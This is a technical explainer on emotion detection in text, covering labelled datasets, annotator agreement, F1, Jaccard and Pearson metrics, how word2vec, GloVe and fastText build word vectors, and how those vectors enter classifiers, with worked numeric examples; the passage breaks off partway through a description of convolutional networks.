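# Pre-trained word embeddings in text emotion detection: why classifiers came to rely on word2vec, GloVe and fastText, and where these fail

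## Emotion detection in text and the shortage of labelled examples

Emotion detection in text means assigning emotions to a piece of writing, such as anger to a tweet or fear to a line of a fairy tale. It grew out of sentiment analysis, which usually only sorts text into positive, negative and neutral. From about 2014 to 2019, most neural systems for emotion detection took pre-trained word embeddings as their input. These embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, computed beforehand from billions of words of unlabelled text. The best-known sets are word2vec, GloVe and fastText. Researchers turned to them largely because they had so little text labelled with emotions.

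Emotion detection usually means identifying the writer's emotion as other people judge it. In *SemEval-2025 Task 11*, a recent competition, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) ask for the emotion that most people would believe the speaker felt. This can be hard to judge. When a newsreader reports a refugee crisis, the event is sad, but nobody can tell from the sentence whether the newsreader is sad.

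### Forms of the task and ways of labelling

In its simplest form, the task is to choose exactly one emotion from a fixed list. *Emotions from text* (Alm, Roth and Sproat, 2005), an early study of children's stories, defined it as assigning each sentence one of *k* classes, including "neutral". But a sentence about a traveller who is pleasantly surprised by the locals expresses both happiness and surprise, so multi-label systems return a set of emotions, which may be empty. Other systems return a number. In *SemEval-2018 Task 1* (Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2018), a competition, systems had to rate the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness in a tweet from 0 to 1, and also its valence, meaning how positive or negative the writer's state is, on the same scale.

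The lists of emotions come from psychology. Paul Ekman proposed six basic ones: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Robert Plutchik added trust and anticipation and arranged his eight in opposing pairs (joy and sadness, anger and fear, trust and disgust, anticipation and surprise). Another tradition replaces categories with positions along three dimensions: valence, arousal (how calm or excited) and dominance (how much in control). Mohammad (2020) notes in the survey *Sentiment Analysis* that psychologists still dispute whether any emotions are basic. Ekman's list nevertheless became the default. Bostan and Klinger (2018) compared 14 data sets in *An Analysis of Annotated Corpora for Emotion Classification in Text* and found that nine used his six emotions with small variations.

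### Why labels were scarce

Labelling text for emotion requires someone to read every sentence, and usually more than one person does. For *Identifying Expressions of Emotion in Text*, Aman and Szpakowicz (2007) collected 5,205 sentences from 173 blog posts. Four judges labelled them over three months, with two judges assigned to each sentence. Crowdsourcing is faster but requires many judgements. Mohammad and colleagues gathered about 700,000 for some 22,000 tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish, or roughly 32 per tweet.

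Many of those judgements went into the intensity scores. People are inconsistent when they rate feelings with numbers, so the organisers used best-worst scaling, which *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) had already applied to tweets. An annotator sees four tweets and picks, for example, the angriest and the least angry. Those two answers settle five of the six possible pairwise comparisons. A tweet's score is the share of times annotators picked it as angriest minus the share they picked it as least angry, rescaled to 0 to 1. The results are fairly stable. When the organisers randomly split the judgements into halves and scored the tweets from each half, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.92.

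Agreement on categories is much weaker. Researchers report it as kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Alm and colleagues measured 0.24 to 0.51 on fairy tales, depending on the annotators and the stories. On the English tweets of 2018, kappa averaged 0.21 over all twelve options and 0.40 over four basic emotions, although any two annotators gave the same answer about 83 per cent of the time. Most emotions are absent from most tweets, so two people who tick few boxes will often agree by chance. Kappa was higher for the blog sentences, from 0.60 for surprise to 0.79 for fear, probably in part because Aman and Szpakowicz found their posts by searching for words such as "happy" and "afraid", which favours open displays of emotion. Even there, kappa fell from 0.72 for strong emotions to 0.37 for weak ones, where one judge saw a mild emotion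 and another saw none.

Early projects discarded sentences that annotators disagreed on, which is the main reason their data sets are so small. *Characteristics of high agreement affect annotation in text* (Alm, 2010) describes the full fairy-tale collection, which has 176 stories and more than 15,000 sentences. Two annotators each gave every sentence a main emotion and a background mood, and a sentence counted as "high agreement" only if all four labels matched. *Modeling Emotional Trajectories in Written Stories Utilizing Transformers and Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2024) notes that researchers have mostly worked with subsets of this kind. Discarding disputed sentences also reduced the blog data to 1,290 sentences with one of Ekman's emotions, plus 600 without emotion.

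The third data set that recurs in this literature is ISEAR, a psychological survey. About 3,000 people in many countries described situations in which they had felt one of seven emotions, so the label comes from the person who had the feeling. Agrawal, An and Papagelis (2018), in *Learning Emotion-enriched Word Representations*, used all three in the following sizes:

| Data set | Text | Originally collected | Used for comparison | Emotions kept |
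|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alm | fairy tales | over 15,000 sentences | 1,207 | 5 |
| Aman | blogs | 5,205 sentences | 1,290 | 6 |
| ISEAR | personal reports | 7,665 reports | 5,412 | 5 |

Alm merged anger with disgust in the fairy-tale dataset, leaving five emotions, partly because examples were scarce. Of the first 1,580 sentences her group labelled, about 14 (0.89 per cent) were marked as disgusted. Each of the two smaller datasets contains only about 5,000 different words.

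Mohammad and colleagues argue that sentences on which all annotators agree are easier for a classifier than the text it will meet in use. For their own tweets, they accepted an emotion if two of seven annotators had marked it. The early sets kept only sentences with full agreement, so scores on them are likely to overstate how well the systems work in use.

The small data sets are hard to combine because their labels do not match. To merge the 14 data sets, Bostan and Klinger had to map 44 additional labels, among them "worry", "fun" and "enthusiasm", to a common list of eleven, and they did not convert the dimensional scores. They then trained classifiers on each set and tested them on the others. Classifiers nearly always did best on the kind of text they were trained on, and training on all the data at once did not beat training on a well-chosen part of it for any data set.

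Researchers also eased the shortage by using hashtags as labels, a method known as distant supervision. A tweet that ends in "#anger" can serve as an example of anger once the hashtag is removed, and they collected millions of tweets this way. The labels are noisy. The review *Emotion Detection in Text* (Seyeditabari, Tabari and Zadrozny, 2018) describes an experiment by Purver and Battersby in which classifiers trained on such tweets were tested on 1,000 tweets labelled by people. F-scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.77 depending on the emotion. The method also works only where people tag their own feelings, so it did little for blogs, stories or news.

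The shortage has since eased. Muhammad and colleagues released over 100,000 labelled texts in more than 30 languages, but the training set for each language is still modest, ranging from about 900 texts for Algerian Arabic to about 3,700 for Nigerian Pidgin.

### Measuring a system

Plain accuracy, the share of texts a system labels correctly, is misleading when some emotions are rare. Suppose that 90 of 100 texts are joyful and 10 fearful. A program that always answers "joy" is 90 per cent accurate and useless for finding fear. The F1 score exposes this. For each emotion, precision *P* is the share of the system's answers of that emotion that are right, recall *R* is the share of the true cases it finds, and

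F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

For joy, the program has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.95. For fear, its F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each emotion, here 0.47, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

For multi-label output, Mohammad and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of emotions shared by the correct and predicted sets divided by the number that occur in either. If the correct answer is {joy, surprise} and the system returns {joy, trust}, the sets share one of three emotions, so the score is 1/3. The final figure is the average over all tweets.

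For intensity and valence the usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and records how closely two series of numbers follow a straight line. With correct intensities *x* and predictions *y*,

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² · Σ(*y* − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Take three tweets with correct intensities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The predictions 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 give *r* = 0.5. The predictions 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give a perfect 1, although they are too high for the mild tweet and too low for the strong one. Pearson correlation rewards the right pattern and ignores errors of scale.

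### Counting words

Before word vectors, one main source of a system's knowledge about words was an emotion lexicon, a list of words with human ratings of the emotions each one calls up. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, built by crowdsourcing, covers about 14,000 English words and Plutchik's eight emotions. The older WordNet-Affect has 4,787 words.

The simplest program counts how many words associated with each emotion occur in a sentence and returns the emotion with the most. It needs no training data. Aman and Szpakowicz, in *Using Roget's Thesaurus for Fine-grained Emotion Recognition*, ran such a program with WordNet-Affect on their blog sentences. It was right 94 per cent of the time when it labelled a sentence as disgust, but it found only 10 per cent of the sentences expressing disgust, for an F1 of 0.18. This combination of high precision and low recall is typical of lexicons. They can lack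 common emotional words, as with "lol", which was one of the blogs' most frequent words for happiness but was in neither of the two lexicons that Aman and Szpakowicz had tried a year earlier. A sentence can also express an emotion without using an emotion word, as "What if nothing goes as planned?" expresses fear.

The other source was the labelled data itself. A bag-of-words classifier represents a text as a count for every word in the vocabulary, ignoring word order, and training gives each word a weight for each emotion. Aman and Szpakowicz trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on such counts from the same blog sentences. F1 for disgust rose to 0.57, and average F1 over the six emotions and "no emotion" rose from 0.40 for the lexicon program to 0.53.

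Classifiers based on word counts could fail when the training data was less suitable. Alm and colleagues tried only to separate emotional from neutral sentences in 1,580 lines of the Grimms' fairy tales. Their bag-of-words classifier was right 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for always answering "neutral", and with different tuning it did worse than that baseline. They concluded that the data set was too small. On English tweets, with between 1,533 and 2,252 training examples for each emotion, the word-count baseline of the 2018 competition reached a Pearson correlation of only 0.52 when predicting emotion intensity. The winning team, which combined lexicons with models pre-trained on far larger collections of text, reached 0.80.

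### "Furious" and "livid"

The weakness lies in how a bag of words treats a word it has not met. To see it, one needs the last step of the classifier. For each emotion the classifier adds up the weights of the words present and obtains a score *z*. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

A neural classifier also usually ends by using softmax to turn a score for each emotion into a probability, but it has further layers of adjustable weights between the input and the scores. Softmax turns scores of 2 for joy, 0.5 for surprise and −1 for anger into probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. In the multi-label form, a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), replaces softmax and converts each score separately. The same scores then give 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the system returns both joy and surprise.

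Suppose the training data include "I was furious about the delay", labelled as anger, but never the word "livid". Training changes a word's weight in proportion to its count in each text. The weight linking "furious" to anger grows, say to 2, while the weights for "livid" stay at their starting value of zero because its count is always zero. With six emotions, all other weights at zero and no built-in preference for any class, the classifier gives "She was furious" a probability of anger of exp(2) / (exp(2) + 5), or about 0.60. It gives "She was livid" a probability of 1/6 for every emotion. A real classifier also learns how common each emotion is, so on the blog data it would lean towards happiness, which accounts for 536 of the 1,290 emotional sentences. Even three occurrences of "livid" would not have helped, because Aman and Szpakowicz dropped every word that occurred three times or fewer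 to remove misspellings and other rare words.

They tried to supply the missing link from *Roget's Thesaurus*, which groups related words in a hierarchy. They scored the similarity of two words from 0 to 16 by their distance in the hierarchy, and kept every word that scored at least 12 against "happy", "sad", "anger", "disgust", "surprise" or "fear". The list for fear included "terror" and "panic", but also "faith" and "sounds". Adding these lists to the word counts raised the average F1 from 0.53 to 0.56, and adding WordNet-Affect as well raised it to 0.59. Knowing which words were similar therefore helped, but the method covered only words in the thesaurus and counted some loosely related words as similar.

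Word vectors offer a similarity that needs no thesaurus. A vector is just an ordered list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries and |*a*| is the arrow's length. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. In a bag of words, "furious" is a 1 in one position and "livid" a 1 in another, so their cosine is 0, the same as for "furious" and "table". Suppose instead that each word had two numbers, (0.9, 0.1) for "furious", (0.8, 0.2) for "livid" and (0.1, 0.9) for "table". The cosine of "furious" and "livid" is then 0.99, and that of "furious" and "table" 0.22. The classifier now has weights for the two numbers and none for individual words. If training on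 "furious" sets the anger weights to 2 and −1, "furious" scores 1.7 for anger and "livid" scores 1.4, without a single labelled sentence that contains it.

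## 2013 to 2017: how word2vec, GloVe and fastText turn words into vectors

The two-number vectors for "furious" and "livid" above are made-up examples. Real word vectors usually have 50 to 300 numbers. Three programs produced most of the vectors that emotion researchers used: word2vec from Google (2013), GloVe from Stanford University (2014) and fastText from Facebook (2016).

Word2vec, GloVe and fastText all rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) credits the idea to a 1954 article by the linguist Zellig Harris. A reader who has never seen "livid" can guess from "She was livid when the airline lost her bags" and "He was livid with the referee" that it means something like "furious", which appears in the same contexts. The programs do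 something similar with arithmetic, using billions of words of text.

### word2vec: predicting the neighbours

Before 2013, researchers had already obtained word vectors as a by-product of training neural networks to predict the next word of a text, but the training was slow. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) mentions one such network that needed about eight weeks on a single processor to train on 320 million words. Much of the computation came from the hidden layer, a stage between input and output that lets a network represent complicated patterns. Mikolov and colleagues removed this layer, which made the model cruder but let it train on far more text. Their method learned good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

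Word2vec comes in two versions. CBOW, short for continuous bag of words, predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the words around it, and worked best with four words on each side. It is called a bag of words because averaging discards word order. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. For each position in the text, it picks a random window size between 1 and a maximum, which was 10 in these experiments, and predicts that many words on each side. It therefore always predicts the adjacent words, but predicts a word ten places away only one time in ten.

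To compare versions, Mikolov and colleagues wrote a test of 19,544 analogies, such as "big is to bigger as small is to what?". The program computes

vector("bigger") − vector("big") + vector("small")

and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Only the exact word counts as correct. That such sums work at all surprised the researchers, and the best-known case is "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which lands nearest to "queen". With 640-dimensional vectors and the same 320 million words, skip-gram answered 55 per cent of the questions about meaning and CBOW 24 per cent. On questions about grammar CBOW was slightly ahead, with 64 per cent to 59. CBOW is also faster, and Google's advice to users was to prefer skip-gram for infrequent words.

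The analogy test's questions about meaning cover capital cities, currencies, American cities and their states, and pairs such as "brother" and "sister", but not feelings. Analogy accuracy became the usual measure of word vectors and was also the main target in GloVe's design, so developers tuned these vectors for geography and grammar. Analogy scores don't show whether the same settings suit emotion.

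### Negative sampling

Skip-gram gives each word a word vector *v*, used when the word is in the middle, and a context vector *u*, used when it is a neighbour. Goldberg and Levy (2014) suggest in *word2vec Explained* that the two are kept separate because a word such as "dog" rarely occurs next to itself, so the score for that pair should be low. If the word had only one vector, the score would be the dot product of that vector with itself, which cannot be negative.

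In its basic form the model uses a softmax to turn products of vectors into probabilities. The probability of meeting the word *c* near the word *w* is

*p*(*c* | *w*) = exp(*u*_c · *v*_w) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ · *v*_w),

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. With a million words, every single pair in the text would require a million products. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this with an easier problem, which is to tell a pair that occurred in the text from pairs made up at random. For each real pair, training adjusts the vectors to increase

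log σ(*u*₊ · *v*) + Σᵢ log σ(−*u*ᵢ · *v*), with *i* running from 1 to *k*.

Here *v* is the word vector of the middle word, *u*₊ is the context vector of the neighbour that actually occurred, and *u*₁ to *u*ₖ are the context vectors of *k* words drawn at random, called negative samples. σ is the sigmoid from the multi-label classifier above, and log is the natural logarithm. The left-hand term grows when the real pair has a large product, and the sum grows when the random pairs have small or negative ones. The exact objective uses the average over all possible random draws, which the program approximates with *k* of them. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 negative samples for small collections of text and 2 to 5 for large ones. With *k* = 5, each pair requires six products instead of a million.

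Goldberg and Levy point out that without the random pairs, the model could score almost perfectly by making all the vectors identical and long. Every pair would then have a probability close to 1, and the vectors would be useless.

Frequent words need special treatment at two points. When drawing negative samples, the program raises each word's frequency to the power 3/4. A word that is 100 times as common as another is then only about 32 times as likely to come up. Mikolov and colleagues chose the exponent because it worked best in their tests. The program also skips many occurrences of very common words, since "the" stands near nearly everything and reveals little about its neighbours. It drops an occurrence of a word with relative frequency *f* with probability

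1 − √(*t* / *f*), where *t* is typically 0.00001.

Subsampling removes about 98.6 per cent of the occurrences of a word that makes up 5 per cent of the text, but leaves words with a frequency below *t* untouched. On a billion words of news, it cut training time with five negative samples from 38 minutes to 14 and raised accuracy on analogies from 59 to 60 per cent. Goldberg and Levy noticed that it also makes a window reach further into the sentence than its nominal size, because the program deletes the words before it forms the windows.

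### One training step by hand

Suppose the text contains "furious" near "shouted", and the program draws "table" as its only negative sample. Let the vectors have two numbers each, with these starting values:

- word vector of "furious": *v* = (1, 0)
- context vector of "shouted": *u*₊ = (0, 1)
- context vector of "table": *u*₁ = (1, 0)

The dot product for "shouted" is 0, so the model gives the real pair a probability of σ(0) = 0.5. The dot product for "table" is 1, so the false pair gets σ(1) = 0.731, which is higher than the real pair's probability when it should be lower.

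Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, derives the corrections. For each pair, the error *e* is the model's probability minus the right answer, which is 1 for a real pair and 0 for a random one. The errors here are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for "shouted" and 0.731 − 0 = 0.731 for "table". Each vector then moves by an amount proportional to the error and to the vector on the other side of the pair:

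new *u* = *u* − η · *e* · *v*

new *v* = *v* − η · (*e*₊ · *u*₊ + *e*₁ · *u*₁)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The word2vec software starts at 0.025 by default, but 0.5 makes the movement easier to see.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| context vector of "shouted" | (0, 1) | (0.25, 1) |
| context vector of "table" | (1, 0) | (0.634, 0) |
| word vector of "furious" | (1, 0) | (0.634, 0.25) |
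| probability of "furious" with "shouted" | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| probability of "furious" with "table" | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The vector for "furious" now points more towards the vector for "shouted" and has a smaller component in the direction it shared with "table". The objective has risen from −2.01 to −1.42.

When "furious" and "livid" each occur near "shouted", training pulls both their vectors towards the same context vector. Over many sentences, two words with the same neighbours end up with vectors that point in similar directions, although no step compares the words directly. Rong likens this to strings that drag each vector back and forth until the positions settle.

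Goldberg and Levy call this intuitive account "very hand-wavy" and write that they "don't really know" why the method produces good word vectors.

### GloVe: fitting a table of counts

Word2vec processes text one window at a time, so it handles a common pair of words again each time the pair occurs. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) objected that this wastes the repetition in the data. Their method, GloVe (Global Vectors), counts once how often words occur near each other, then fits vectors to those counts.

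The counts form a co-occurrence matrix *X*, a table with a row and a column for every word. The entry *X*ᵢⱼ records how often word *j* occurs within ten words of word *i* on either side. A word *d* places away adds 1/*d*, so distant neighbours count less. In the sentence "She was furious and shouted at him", the row for "furious" gains 1 each for "was" and "and", 1/2 each for "she" and "shouted", 1/3 for "at" and 1/4 for "him". Between 75 and 95 per cent of the cells remain empty, depending on the vocabulary and the text, and GloVe leaves them out of training.

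Dividing an entry by its row total *X*ᵢ gives *P*ᵢⱼ = *X*ᵢⱼ / *X*ᵢ, the probability that a neighbour of word *i* is word *j*. Pennington and colleagues argue that meaning shows up most clearly in ratios of these probabilities. Their example uses "ice" and "steam", with counts from 6 billion words:

| Neighbour | Probability near "ice" | Probability near "steam" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 0.00019 | 0.000022 | 8.9 |
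| gas | 0.000066 | 0.00078 | 0.085 |
| water | 0.0030 | 0.0022 | 1.36 |
| fashion | 0.000017 | 0.000018 | 0.96 |

"Water" is by far the most probable neighbour of both "ice" and "steam", so its raw probability doesn't help distinguish them. The ratio of a word's probability of appearing near "ice" to its probability of appearing near "steam" is more useful. It is well above 1 for words typical of ice, well below 1 for words typical of steam, and close to 1 for words related to both, like "water", or to neither, like "fashion".

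Pennington and colleagues wanted the difference between two word vectors to express this ratio. Let *w*ᵢ be the vector of word *i* and *w̃*ₖ the context vector of word *k*. Taking the product of a difference with a context vector gives a subtraction, (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ) · *w̃*ₖ = *w*ᵢ · *w̃*ₖ − *w*ⱼ · *w̃*ₖ, whereas a ratio is a division. The logarithm converts one into the other, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. The requirement therefore holds if

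*w*ᵢ · *w̃*ₖ = log *P*ᵢₖ = log *X*ᵢₖ − log *X*ᵢ.

The last term depends only on word *i*, so a separate adjustable number *b*ᵢ can take its place. Adding a matching number *b̃*ₖ for the neighbour treats the two words alike, as it should, since "ice" is near "solid" exactly when "solid" is near "ice". The result is the equation that GloVe tries to satisfy for every pair that occurs:

*w*ᵢ · *w̃*ₖ + *b*ᵢ + *b̃*ₖ = log *X*ᵢₖ.

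No set of short vectors can satisfy millions of such equations exactly. GloVe minimises the weighted sum of squared errors,

*J* = Σᵢⱼ *f*(*X*ᵢⱼ) · (*w*ᵢ · *w̃*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *b̃*ⱼ − log *X*ᵢⱼ)²,

in which the weight *f*(*x*) equals (*x* / 100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for all others. A pair with a count of 1 gets a weight of 0.03, one with a count of 10 gets 0.18, and one with a count of 100,000 gets no more than one with 100. Rare pairs are mostly noise, and without a ceiling the commonest pairs would dominate. At the end GloVe adds each word's two vectors together, which usually improves the results a little.

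On the analogy test, with 6 billion tokens (running words and punctuation marks) and 300 dimensions, GloVe answered 71.7 per cent of the questions correctly, skip-gram 69.1 and CBOW 65.7. Pennington and colleagues report that GloVe is more accurate for any given training time, but their comparison may have put word2vec at a disadvantage. The word2vec program made only one pass through the text, so they lengthened its training by adding negative samples, and its accuracy fell beyond about ten of these. More passes might have worked better. They also describe the two approaches as not very different. If the terms of skip-gram's softmax objective are grouped by word pair, each pair's term is multiplied by its entry in the same matrix *X*, so both methods compress the same evidence about which words occur together.

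### fastText: adding up the pieces of a word

Word2vec and GloVe treat each word as an indivisible unit. They relate "angry" to "angrily" only through the words that appear near each, and a word missing from the training text has no vector. This is a serious limitation in languages where words take many forms. Most French and Spanish verbs have more than forty forms and Finnish nouns have fifteen cases, which makes many ordinary forms rare.

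Bojanowski and colleagues kept the skip-gram objective with negative sampling and changed how the word vector comes about. FastText puts a marker at each end of the word, turning "angry" into "<angry>", and cuts this into every sequence of three to six characters. The three-letter pieces are

<an, ang, ngr, gry, ry>

and there are four pieces of four characters, three of five and two of six. The markers distinguish the beginning or end of a word from its middle, so that "ry>" is an ending and "<an" a beginning. The whole word "<angry>" also counts as a piece, which makes fifteen in all. Each piece *g* has its own vector *z*_g, and the word vector is their sum:

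*v* = Σ_g *z*_g.

Training works as in the hand calculation, except that a correction to "angry" goes to all fifteen piece vectors. "Angrily" also benefits from the correction because it shares pieces such as "<ang" and "angr". To save memory, fastText uses a fixed formula to assign the pieces to 2 million slots, and pieces in the same slot share a vector.

fastText can build a vector for a word that never occurred in training by adding up the vectors of its pieces. If the training text did not contain "hangry", a blend of "hungry" and "angry", the word would still have eighteen pieces of three to six characters. Ten of them also occur in "angry", including "ang", "ngry" and "angry" itself, so the vector for "hangry" leans towards "angry". It also leans towards "hang", which shares six pieces with it but is unrelated in meaning. Spelling is only a rough guide to meaning, and an unseen word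 has no neighbouring words in the training text to correct its vector.

Bojanowski and colleagues removed each piece from a word in turn to see which ones changed its vector most. For "kindness" they were "ness>", "ness" and "kind", and for "unlucky" the top piece was "<un". These results matter for emotion detection because English forms many emotion words with such prefixes and suffixes. Facebook's researchers suggested in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* that pieces might also help with misspelled words.

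Splitting words into pieces helped most with analogies about grammar. In Czech, accuracy on these rose from 52.8 per cent with plain skip-gram to 77.8 per cent with fastText. On analogies about meaning, accuracy fell from 66.5 to 62.3 per cent in German and barely changed in English. Bojanowski and colleagues also compared cosine similarities with human judgements of how alike two words are. The correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.47 for rare English words but slipped from 0.72 to 0.71 for common ones. With enough text, common words appear in enough contexts to be learned well without the pieces. Even when trained on only 1 per cent of the English Wikipedia, fastText reached 0.45 on the rare words, above the 0.43 of CBOW trained on all of it.

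### The released vectors

Few emotion researchers trained vectors themselves. They downloaded a file in which each line holds a word and its numbers. For GloVe on 6 billion tokens, counting took 85 minutes and each of the 100 rounds of fitting took 14 minutes on 32 processor cores, or about a day in all. Anyone could then reuse the result free of charge. These are the main sets:

| Vectors | Text | Tokens | Vocabulary | Dimensions |
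|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Google News | about 100 billion | 3 million words and phrases | 300 |
| GloVe | Wikipedia 2014 and Gigaword 5 (newswire) | 6 billion | 400,000 | 50, 100, 200, 300 |
| GloVe | Common Crawl (web pages) | 42 billion | 1.9 million | 300 |
| GloVe | Common Crawl, capitals kept | 840 billion | 2.2 million | 300 |
| GloVe | Twitter, 2 billion tweets | 27 billion | 1.2 million | 25, 50, 100, 200 |
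| fastText, English | Wikipedia 2017, web text and news | 16 billion | 1 million | 300 |
| fastText, English | Common Crawl | 600 billion | 2 million | 300 |
| fastText, 157 languages | Wikipedia and Common Crawl | varies by language | varies by language | 300 |
| GloVe, 2024 edition | Wikipedia and Gigaword 5 | 11.9 billion | 1.3 million | 50, 100, 200, 300 |
| GloVe, 2024 edition | Dolma (web pages, books, Reddit) | 220 billion | 1.2 million | 300 |

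The Google News set includes phrases because Mikolov and colleagues joined words that occur together unusually often, such as "New York Times", and treated each phrase as one word. Cultural Cartography, a site that documents the set, quotes Mikolov as writing that the vectors were trained with CBOW, using three negative samples, in about nine hours, although the group's articles give the impression that skip-gram produced them.

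The multilingual fastText set included languages with almost no emotion data. *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) added text from a web crawl, sorted by language line by line, because Wikipedia was too small for most of the languages. Hindi had only 39.7 million tokens from Wikipedia and gained 1.9 billion from the web, while Russian gained 103 billion. Accuracy on Hindi analogies doubled from 16.1 to 32.1 per cent but stayed far below the 72.9 per cent for German. The languages with the least labelled data therefore often had the weakest vectors.

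FastText's multilingual vectors come as a text file, which lists finished word vectors, and as a binary file, from which users can also build vectors for words outside the list. A researcher who loads only the text file loses fastText's main advantage, and "hangry" is again an unknown word unless it is in the vocabulary.

A fixed vocabulary also becomes outdated. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) released the 2024 editions of GloVe in *A New Pair of GloVes*, partly because the 2014 Wikipedia and Gigaword vectors have no entry for "covid". The new edition adds over 700,000 words, including "idk" (for "I don't know") and "microaggression".

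### Emotion learned from neighbouring words

The training objectives of word2vec, GloVe and fastText depend only on which words occur near each other and, for fastText, also on spelling. Mikolov and colleagues describe a trained vector as representing the distribution of contexts in which a word appears, so a vector reflects emotion only to the extent that emotion affects the choice of surrounding words.

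People who write about anger also write about its causes, such as delays and insults, and about what angry people do, such as shouting and slamming doors. Suppose "slammed" were eight times as likely to occur near "furious" as near "heartbroken". As with "ice" and "steam", GloVe would adjust the vectors so that the difference between "furious" and "heartbroken" had a dot product of about log 8, or 2.1, with the context vector of "slammed". Words that name no emotion can become associated with one in the same way. "Funeral" occurs near "grief" and "mourners", so its vector should reflect some sadness. "What if nothing goes as planned?" can express fear, but its words are all common and occur in all kinds of text, so there is little reason for any of their vectors to indicate fear.

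The size of the window affects which associations the vectors capture. Pennington and colleagues found that narrow windows capture more grammar and wide ones more meaning. Nearby words such as "was", "felt" and "about" indicate that "furious" describes a feeling, but they also appear around "delighted", which is one reason why words for opposite feelings end up close together. More distant words in the sentence, such as "insult" or "wedding", are a better clue to which feeling it is.

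The vectors also depend on the source of the training text. In news and encyclopaedia articles, "angry" mostly describes other people, such as voters or residents, while a tweet is more likely to report the writer's own anger. Emotion detection usually aims to identify the writer's emotion, but each word has a single vector that combines all its uses in the training text, whoever felt the emotion. The vectors have no emotion labels either, so although training can place "livid" beside "furious", a classifier still has to learn from labelled sentences that both words mean anger.

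## 2014 to 2018: how the vectors enter an emotion classifier, and why they help

Word vectors supply the first layer of a neural network. Further layers combine the vectors of a sentence's words into one vector and compute a score for each emotion. The example here is "She was livid", for which the bag-of-words classifier described earlier gave every emotion the same probability.

### Looking up the vectors

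A program first splits the text into tokens, here "she", "was" and "livid". Tweets need more processing. Baziotis, Athanasiou and colleagues (2018), in *NTUA-SLP at SemEval-2018 Task 1*, describe a system from the National Technical University of Athens that corrects spelling, splits the hashtag "#TwinPeaks" into "twin" and "peaks", and replaces the smiley ":D" with a marker for laughter. "CANT WAIT" becomes "cant" and "wait" plus markers for capital letters. This shrinks the vocabulary but keeps the clues that capitals and smileys give.

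The embedding layer is a table *E* with one row for each word and one column for each dimension. With two dimensions and four words it could look like this:

| Row | Word | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | she | (0.1, 0.2) |
| 2 | was | (0, 0.2) |
| 3 | livid | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 4 | furious | (0.9, 0.1) |

In a bag of words, "livid" would be (0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying this by the table gives

(0, 0, 1, 0) · *E* = (0.8, 0.2),

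which is simply row 3, so real programs skip the multiplication and read the row. The multiplication still matters in principle, because it makes the entries of *E* weights like those of any other layer, and training can adjust them. A researcher can fill the table with random numbers and train them along with the classifier, load pre-trained vectors and freeze them, or load pre-trained vectors and fine-tune them.

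Some words in a data set have no pre-trained vector. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used a collection of film reviews with 18,765 different words. The Google News vectors covered 16,448 of them, and Kim gave the others random values. The classifier in *Text Classification Improved by Integrating Bidirectional LSTM with Two-dimensional Max Pooling* (2016) likewise draws each number in a missing word's vector at random from between −0.1 and 0.1.

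### Averaging

The simplest way to get from word vectors *x*₁ to *x*ₙ to one sentence vector is to average them:

*r* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *x*ᵢ.

The average vector for "She was livid" is (0.3, 0.2). With the anger weights of 2 and −1 from the earlier example, the sentence scores 0.4 for anger, and "She was furious" scores 0.5. "Livid" scored 1.4 on its own, but averaging it with "she" (0) and "was" (−0.2) lowers the score. Training makes up for this with larger weights. If the weights grow to 10 and −5 and the other five emotions score zero, softmax gives "She was furious" a 0.71 probability of anger and "She was livid" 0.60. The bag-of-words classifier gave the same two sentences 0.60 and 0.17.

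Averaging discards word order, so "I was sad, not angry" and "I was angry, not sad" get the same vector. It also dilutes a single emotional word much more in a long sentence than in a three-word one.

### Convolution

A convolutional neural network (CNN) computes its scores from short runs of neighbouring words. Its basic part is a filter, a set of weights *w* that covers *h* words at a time. For the words from position *i* onwards it computes

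*c*ᵢ = *f*(*w* · [*x*ᵢ, …, *x*ᵢ₊ₕ₋₁] + *b*),

where the brackets join the *h* vectors end to end, *b* is an adjustable constant, and *f* in Kim's network replaces negative numbers with zero. The filter slides along the sentence, and the network keeps only the largest value:

*ĉ* = max(*c*₁, *c*₂, …).

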